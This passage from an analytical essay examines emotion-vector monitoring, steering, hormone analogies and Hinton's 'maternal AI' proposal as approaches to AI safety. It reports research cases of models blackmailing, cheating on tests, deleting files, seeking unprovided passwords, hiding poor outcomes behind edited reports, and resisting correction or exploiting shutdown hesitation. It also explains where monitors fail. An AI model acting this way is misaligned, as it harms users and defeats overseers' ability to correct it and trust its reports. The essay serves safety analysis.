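The first practical difficulty is that the vectors track the emotions of every character in a text. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector rose sharply when the model read the executive's plea for secrecy, well before the model planned anything. An alarm based on these vectors in a customer-service agent would go off whenever a customer was desperate. Measuring the vectors only during the agent's turns would help, but an agent asked to write a sad story would still set off the alarm.

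Readings from single tokens are also unreliable. For each of Gemma's vectors, Hollowell searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the token that activated it most. For 53 per cent of the vectors, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the passages that most strongly activated both the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors. The vectors picked out emotional passages much better than emotional words, so an alarm should probably average its readings over a passage.

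Hollowell's figures allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The middle vector was 2.08 standard deviations more active on its own stories than on ordinary text, and the weakest was 1.01. If activity on ordinary text followed a bell curve, about 2 per cent of ordinary text would trigger an alarm set at the level of the stories for the middle vector, and 16 per cent would for the weakest. An agent that writes thousands of tokens an hour would set it off often. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases.

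An alarm for desperation would miss some misbehaviour at any threshold. Blackmail became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's nervousness, and the model then seemed confident. In Claude Mythos Preview, destructive actions, such as deleting someone's files, tended to follow a rise in positive emotions and a fall in negative ones, even without steering.

The system card also describes a feature for unsafe and risky code. The closest emotion vectors, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction. Any one of them accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature vector's squared length (0.13² = 0.017). Engineers worried about risky code should monitor the feature directly and use emotion vectors as an additional check.

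### Turning the signal up or down

Steering can change behaviour immediately, without retraining, and an engineer can vary its strength. The results so far are a reason not to run an agent with "calm" permanently raised. The agent might cheat less, but it might also flatter its users and delete files with less thought.

Steering only when needed would limit these side effects. For example, engineers could steer the coding agent slightly toward "calm" after its third failed test, but not before it runs a delete command. They would have to measure cheating, destructive actions, flattery and unfinished work together in the same model, at several steering strengths. They should also test a "cautious" direction and a random direction of the same size. If steering toward "cautious" reduces both cheating and deletion, engineers don't need an artificial mood.

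Strengthening a feature further may even reverse the effect. In the session where Claude Mythos Preview searched for passwords it had not been given, Anthropic found that suppressing the feature for risky code made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common, while a larger one suppressed it. An engineer who tested only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

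Training can change a model more permanently. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly rejected their answers. After eight turns, Gemma 3 27B had expressed strong distress in more than 70 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Reassuring the model in the prompt helped but left strong distress in 10.5 per cent of responses. The researchers then trained it on 280 pairs of answers to prefer the calm one in each pair. Across all their tests, strongly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, and the model's scores on the mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall.

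The same training could teach a model to hide the signal instead of losing it. Anthropic warns that this habit might spread to other kinds of dishonesty. Its researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 already represents "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally cause anger. Soligo and colleagues report that their training reduced both the internal and the visible signs of negative emotion in Gemma. They still advise developers to prevent the instability earlier in training, because removing its expression may not be enough in more capable models.

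Anthropic's researchers suggest intervening even earlier, by adding examples of people and AI systems coping well with setbacks to a model's pretraining text. If the vectors come from human writing, this should weaken the link between failure and desperate measures. To test this, engineers could train two small models on text that differs only in those examples, then give both the same impossible coding tasks. They would need to compare how often each model cheats as well as how calm it sounds, because a model that had only learned to sound calm would cheat just as much.

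## Biological properties that do not transfer, and what they cost

A mechanism that works well in an animal can cause trouble in an AI system. The animal may have needed it because of a limit that software doesn't have. The mechanism may also depend on another component that the engineer left out, have an unwanted side effect, or introduce a new weakness.

### Broadcasting to components that have addresses

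A body can't run a separate nerve to each of its trillions of cells, so it releases a chemical and the cells with the right receptor respond. The same chemical often has several jobs. Oxytocin makes the uterus contract during birth, releases milk and, in the brain, helps start maternal behaviour. *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* (Numan, 2016) explains that oxytocin in the blood hardly enters the brain, so neurons release it there separately. The blood-brain barrier therefore keeps oxytocin's signals in the body separate from those in the brain.

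A program can send one number to the deletion check and a different one to the part that writes emails. If both read a shared "hormone" instead, an engineer who raises it to prevent deletions may also change the emails.

Sharing a signal can still make sense, because engineers can test one shared setting far more thoroughly than a dozen separate ones. But this reason does not depend on the analogy with hormones.

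### A signal without its partner

Some neurons in the hypothalamus of mice carry the oxytocin receptor in mothers but not in virgin females, fathers or virgin males. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025) applied a drug that activates the receptor to slices of this region. The neurons from six mothers became much more active, while those from six virgin females did not change. Prolactin, which is high in nursing mothers, probably switches on the gene for the receptor, so oxytocin can act on these cells only after another hormone has made them sensitive to it.

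Receptors can also be lost later. *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress* reports that long social isolation reduces oxytocin receptors without necessarily reducing oxytocin release. A monitor that tracked only the hormone would not detect this loss.

A neuromodulator's effect depends on what the circuit is already doing, even when the receptors for it are present. Eve Marder's laboratory has studied this for decades in a circuit of about 30 neurons that moves the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The neuromodulator proctolin speeds up a slow stomach rhythm but has little effect on one that is already fast.

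Raising dopamine can improve working memory or impair it. Researchers usually describe this relationship as an inverted U, in which both too little and too much dopamine make memory worse. In 1997 Kimberg, D'Esposito and Farah gave volunteers a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. It improved performance in people with low working-memory capacity and impaired it in people with high capacity, although later drug studies gave mixed results.

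Suppose performance at a dopamine level d is d × (10 − d). Raising dopamine by 2 improves performance from 21 to 25 in a person who starts at 3, but reduces it from 24 to 16 in a person who starts at 6. An engineer could therefore test an artificial neuromodulator on one agent, see an improvement, and then make a second agent worse with the same dose.

### Tolerance, addiction and oscillation

People who take morphine for weeks often need more of it for the same relief, because their cells respond less. This adaptation is useful elsewhere in the body because it keeps cells sensitive to changes when the background level of a signal shifts. An engineer who copies it into an AI system also gets tolerance, along with the same dip in caution that suppressed production of artificial cortisol could cause.

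Suppose an agent's caution equals its sensitivity times the hormone level, both normally 1, and its sensitivity slowly adjusts until caution is back at 1. If an operator raises the hormone level to 4, caution jumps to 4, then slowly returns to 1 as sensitivity falls to 0.25. When the operator returns the level to 1, caution drops to 0.25, a quarter of what it was before the intervention.

Addiction comes from a reward system that also has good uses. In some tests, rats press a lever more for access to pups than for cocaine, according to Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*. Cocaine acts on the same dopamine system that helps a mother tolerate the burdens of care. A reward strong enough to keep an AI agent caring for people to its own detriment would likewise give the agent a strong incentive to trigger that reward another way if it found one.

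Real glands oscillate, as artificial ones can when their feedback is delayed. The adrenal glands release stress hormones in roughly hourly pulses, which continued when Jamie Walker and colleagues gave rats a constant infusion of CRH. This rhythm may benefit an animal's tissues, but it serves no purpose in a coding agent.

### One signal as a single point of failure

If researchers delete the prolactin receptor from a mouse's medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, she still produces milk for her pups but does not care for them. Jamieson and Kohl cite this result in their review, which draws mainly on rodents. Researchers can also induce care. Logeman and colleagues mention old experiments in which blood plasma from nursing mothers made virgin females carry pups to their nests.

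Both have counterparts in software. A bug that holds a shared caution signal at zero would disable every safeguard that reads it, and an attacker who could write to the signal could do the same. Two safeguards that each fail 1 per cent of the time fail together once in 10,000 cases if their failures are independent, but at least once in 100 if both depend on a signal that itself fails 1 per cent of the time.

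Mice avoid this problem by using smell, sound and touch to recognise their young. Their maternal behaviour changes little if they lose one of these senses, but is seriously impaired if they lose two or more. An engineer would do better to copy this redundancy than the single receptor.

### Geoffrey Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, wants to model AI's relationship with people on a mother's relationship with her child. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said at the Ai4 conference in August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

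Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, and Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, report Hinton's argument that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He argues that smart AI agents will try to stay alive and gain more control, and that people can't keep them submissive because agents much smarter than people will find ways around any restriction. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He thinks most AI mothers would keep their maternal instincts because they wouldn't want us to die.

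Hinton said at the conference that it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically. When an interviewer asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really". He still holds the view, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that his comments at a summit in New York started a dispute with cognitive scientists.

The comparison with a baby uses the word "control" loosely. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't stop her from moving to another country. It can influence her because she already wants it to be well. People could therefore influence an AI in this way only if it already cared about them, and the example of the baby doesn't show how to build such an AI.

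Hinton's claim that AI mothers would keep their instincts depends on the same incentive the warehouse agent had to resist a new set point, not on biology. That incentive protects bad goals as well as good ones, so if the maternal instinct were slightly wrong, the AI would have a reason to protect the error.

### Defenders and critics

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, proposed a similar approach without the maternal element. illuminem reports that he wants hard-wired guardrails such as "submission to humans" and "empathy", along with simple rules such as not running people over. Hinton, however, said that submission would fail.

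The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are bound up with chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, as TechCentral.ie reports. The missing chemistry alone can't settle the matter, because software might copy what the chemistry does. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, a response to Thagard, agrees that the proposal is implausible but argues that the problem isn't only biochemical and that a machine which simulates emotion does so strategically. A better test is whether an AI system would have what maternal care needs in order to work.

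AI researcher Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton's idea was "the wrong way to frame it" and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI. Both objections are about whether people should want to depend on AI as a baby depends on its mother, not about hormones.

### What maternal care needs

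In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré asks whether a maternal instinct exists. Rodents certainly have a circuit for it. Damage to the medial preoptic area stops female rats from grooming pups, carrying them to the nest or building one, without greatly affecting their movement or senses. But "instinct" is a poor description if it suggests something fixed. Jamieson and Kohl describe the circuit as highly plastic, and the same animal may care for pups, ignore them or attack them.

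Hormones prepare this circuit during pregnancy, and their order matters. In mice, oestradiol can bring on maternal behaviour within hours of a fall in progesterone, but long exposure to oestradiol after that fall makes mice worse at carrying pups and building nests. Prolactin makes mice approach pups more readily. Oxytocin helps maternal behaviour begin around birth. Mice that lack it start caring for pups later, but once they start, they differ little from other mice.

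Numan likewise concludes that hormones start maternal care in most mammals but don't maintain it. Experience probably strengthens the connections that keep a mother interested in her young. Virgin female rats can learn to care for pups through repeated contact, even after researchers remove their ovaries or pituitary gland. Human care depends even less on hormones, which helps explain why people who have never given birth can be devoted adoptive parents.

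This makes artificial oxytocin much less attractive to an engineer. If experience can produce lasting care without the hormones, the learning is the part worth studying, and AI developers already have many ways to train a system.

Hunger can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups, because hunger neurons inhibit the preoptic area. In male mice, weak stimulation of one group of neurons in the amygdala promotes grooming, while stronger stimulation of the same neurons can make them kill pups. A designer who turned up a signal to increase care could therefore cause harm instead.

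Maternal care also ends. Numan writes that mothers in all species are strongly attached to their infants until weaning, and that a mother's work is then largely done. Hinton needs an AI that cares for people for as long as they exist, but an AI that faithfully copied maternal care would eventually stop.

### Whose mother?

A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after birth and then rejects other lambs that try to feed, but a rat will care for pups that aren't hers. Numan explains the difference by where the young live. Lambs wander through a herd and could easily get mixed up, but newborn rats can't leave the nest, so a mother that looks after any pups in her nest is looking after her own.

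Hinton wants AI to care about people in general, and neither ewes nor rats offer a model for that. An AI that bonded like a ewe might protect only its first users, while one that bonded like a rat might care about whoever was using it at the time.

A protective mother can also be dangerous to others. Nursing mice attack unfamiliar adults that come near the litter. Prolactin and oxytocin contribute by making one group of neurons easier to excite, and these neurons promote attack over carrying or nursing pups. An AI that had learned to protect a user might similarly treat an auditor as a threat, especially if the auditor had come to switch it off. Engineers could test for this by having an outsider correct an agent in ways that disadvantage its user, and checking whether the agent deceives or obstructs the outsider more than a baseline agent does.

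*Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* describes how prairie voles that form pairs become aggressive towards strangers as well as affectionate towards their partners. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that men who inhaled oxytocin cooperated more with their own group and, when a rival group posed a threat, were more likely to act against it in defence. If that is right, artificial oxytocin could make an AI favour some people over others.

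### The "love hormone" and trust

De Dreu's findings come from a field with a poor replication record. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play an investment game in which they could send money to a stranger, who might return some of it. Thirteen of the 29 men who inhaled oxytocin sent everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 who inhaled a placebo. That difference of seven people made oxytocin famous as a chemical that creates trust.

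In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment with 677 people. Oxytocin had no overall effect on trust. In a further analysis, the researchers found tentative signs of an effect in less trusting people who had no contact with the other players beforehand, but said this needed confirmation. In 2015, another group had failed to repeat its own earlier finding from a different test of trust.

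The animal evidence is stronger but also mixed. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes voles that formed pair bonds without working oxytocin receptors. In *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, voles without the receptor improved less than normal voles at opening a door to help a companion. Oxytocin seems to matter for helping in prairie voles but not to be necessary for pair bonding.

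Oxytocin's effect also differs between individuals. *A fine line between attack and care* (Rigney, 2024) discusses experiments on mandarin voles that had never mated. Activating oxytocin neurons made caring males approach and retrieve pups faster but had no effect on caring females, perhaps because the females were already close to their maximum speed. In voles that attacked pups, activation reduced the attacks in both sexes, and inhibition increased them. Attacks therefore went with less oxytocin in these experiments, although Rigney calls oxytocin a switch that can promote either nurturing or aggression.

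### What is left without the mother

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) shows that an engineer can build much of the idea without hormones. A "mother" network trains a "child" network in a small simulated world where people get thirsty. The child has two steps to bring a thirsty person water, but it earns a reward for doing its own task instead. If the water is poisoned, the child has to replace it first.

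The design has three parts. A fixed list assigns a grade to each outcome for people, with 0 for poisoning someone, 0.2 for failing to bring water in time and 1 for no harm. The network learns to score each action by the worst grade it may lead to, even if the network acts well afterwards. A veto then removes every action that scores below 0.5. If all of them score below 0.5, the veto leaves only the least harmful ones.

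Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

| Action | Harm grade now | Score with the future included | Passes the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Doing its own task hurts nobody immediately, but it leaves only one step, not enough to replace the water and deliver it.

The veto matters because it applies however large the reward is, whereas under a softer rule a large enough reward can outweigh a low score. Suppose the child multiplied its reward for each action by the score. Bringing clean water would earn 3 × 1 = 3, but a task worth 60 with a score of 0.2 would earn 60 × 0.2 = 12, so the child would choose the task and let the person go thirsty.

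Balogh compared the trained network with a shield, a safety method that uses a complete model of the world to work out which actions to allow. The comparison used 162 starting situations from this world and another in which the network had to avoid saying a harmful word. With no restrictions, 144 ended in avoidable harm. None did with either the shield or the trained network, and the two made the same choices throughout. A shield that considered only immediate harm allowed 18 avoidable failures.

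This is a fair matched baseline, and the result shows that without the biology, the "care" is a shield that the network learned and an update rule protects from later training. The useful discovery is that the judgements can survive while the rest of the network changes, at least in a world this small. Balogh does not claim a new general method of shielding.

In one experiment, the child gained an action called "hide", which earned a high reward and made the reported outcome look fine whatever had happened. A version that had learned from reports hid at almost every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable level of harm while reporting none. A version that judged the recipient's actual state learned not to hide when someone was waiting. A coding agent should therefore be judged by the state of the files rather than by the test report, which it may be able to edit.

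The guarantee holds only in the world that Balogh defined. When two people could ask for water at once, the old scores still allowed the child to do its own task with two steps left, after which it had time to serve only one of them. Hinton worries about a child that is more capable than its mother, but Balogh increased the child's reward and did not test that case. The work also does not establish whether a network that could remove its own veto would keep it.

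Three sensible requirements therefore remain from Hinton's proposal. What happens to people has to affect the system's choices directly, no other reward should be able to outweigh serious harm to them, and later training must not erase either of these properties. All three requirements can be justified without the analogy to mothers, but they are hard to meet outside a simulated world.

### Care that keeps people helpless

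Suppose someone did build an AI that never stopped caring for people. Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that people could lose their own capacity to care about things if AI systems made every choice easy. A good caregiver helps a child become independent, but Hinton's picture has no such stage because people would remain less capable than the AI.

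Rousse also points out that caring is morally neutral in itself, since even a drug cartel cares about its business. An AI that cared deeply about one user's project could harm everyone else to advance it, so a designer still has to specify whom the system should care about and what it must not do for their sake.

Rousse suggests asking whether a system helps a person put a concern into words or does it for them, and whether it clarifies a commitment or makes the decision itself. These questions are vague, but engineers could turn some of them into measurements. For example, they could have two groups of programmers work for a month, one with an agent that explains its choices and one with an agent that fixes everything without explanation, and then compare how well each group works alone.

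### When a familiar word replaces the evidence

TechCentral.ie argues that the mother metaphor does "emotional work" because nobody has a satisfying engineering answer to the problem of control. People know what a mother's love is like, so "maternal AI" can sound like a solution before anyone has specified one. Similarly, a manager who has heard oxytocin called the love hormone may assume that an agent with artificial oxytocin is kind, though the evidence on real oxytocin doesn't support that inference even for people.

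Careful researchers can encourage the same mistake. Balogh promises to remain "free of anthropomorphism throughout", and the mathematics is, but the article also describes a mother, a child, an upbringing and people called Anna and Béla. In the water world, the child's "care" is a table of 27 learned values, one for each combination of action and kind of situation. Readers told that a child has learned to care may expect it to cope with two thirsty people, but they would probably check if they were told about the table instead.

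Researchers could measure this by describing Balogh's system to two groups of engineers, using the family vocabulary with only one. If that group finds fewer faults or is more willing to deploy the system, the vocabulary reduces safety.

### Building something that resembles distress

Mice may help their pups partly because they find the pups' distress calls unpleasant, so a faithful copy of maternal care might have to include something unpleasant too. The calls activate neurons in the lateral habenula, a brain region, that register them as negative. These neurons are also active while an adult carries pups back to the nest, and damage to the region disrupts carrying and nest building in first-time mothers.

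Nobody knows whether an artificial version would feel like anything. Man and Damasio, who proposed robots that regulate their own condition, wanted machines to have an "artificial equivalent of feeling" (SelfAwarePatterns, *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence*, 2019). *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026, in Chinese) covers an interview in which Hinton said he believes AI systems are already conscious, but rarely says so because it makes people resist his other warnings about safety.

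Hinton's critics can avoid the moral problem by holding that feelings need a living body. But anyone who thinks that copying the mechanism of maternal care will produce real care has less reason to be sure that a copied distress mechanism will produce no real distress.

Any suffering could be on an enormous scale, because developers can copy an AI system exactly. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a distress signal is felt, and a million copies of an agent run with it. Because the copies are identical, probably either all of them suffer or none do. A small chance that a million agents suffer is a serious risk to accept in exchange for fewer deleted files.

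Imitating distress would also make an agent harder to control, even if the agent felt nothing. An operator may hesitate to shut down an agent that seems to be suffering, and the agent could learn to exploit that hesitation. If a plain counter prevents as many mistakes as an imitation of distress, an engineer should choose the counter.

### What a ban on biological comparisons would hide

Rejecting every comparison with animals would also be a mistake, because some have been useful. Reinforcement learning and dopamine research have improved each other for decades, and researchers have used human emotion words to find signals in language models that affect cheating.

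Hunger can turn virgin female mice against pups, but not if they have already had repeated contact with pups. Experience seems to protect maternal care from a competing need. Engineers could test for a similar effect in AI by training one agent over thousands of ordinary tasks to ask before deleting files, giving another the same rule only in its prompt, and then putting both under a tight deadline. If the trained agent keeps asking and the other stops, practice has protected the rule. Many engineers would predict this result without the mouse findings, so it would be weak evidence for the analogy, but the test would still be useful.

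In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) makes a broader case for comparing AI with animals. Minai argues that an agent needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning to be useful in a complicated world, and that these abilities also let it deceive and disobey. People don't expect perfect behaviour from other people or from trained dogs, and Minai thinks they should expect only that a generally intelligent AI's behaviour be acceptable almost always and to almost everyone.

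This is a useful warning against promises of perfect safety, but it is too weak as a standard because an AI system, unlike a badly behaved dog, could copy itself or delete a million customers' records. Minai also claims that any generally intelligent agent needs drives rooted in self-preservation. Animals have such drives because those without them died out, but language-model agents already do long and varied work without being given hunger or a fear of death.

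Baldi and Segerie point out that people are dangerous too, and that societies rely on many safeguards at once, including inborn empathy, parents, moral rules, laws, mutual observation and police. They admit that the parallel has limits, because raising a person takes about two decades and developing an AI model about a year, and because all these safeguards together have never made people entirely safe. Still, no society relies on a mother's love alone to keep her grown children from harming others, and it would be strange to rely on a single safeguard of that kind for AI.
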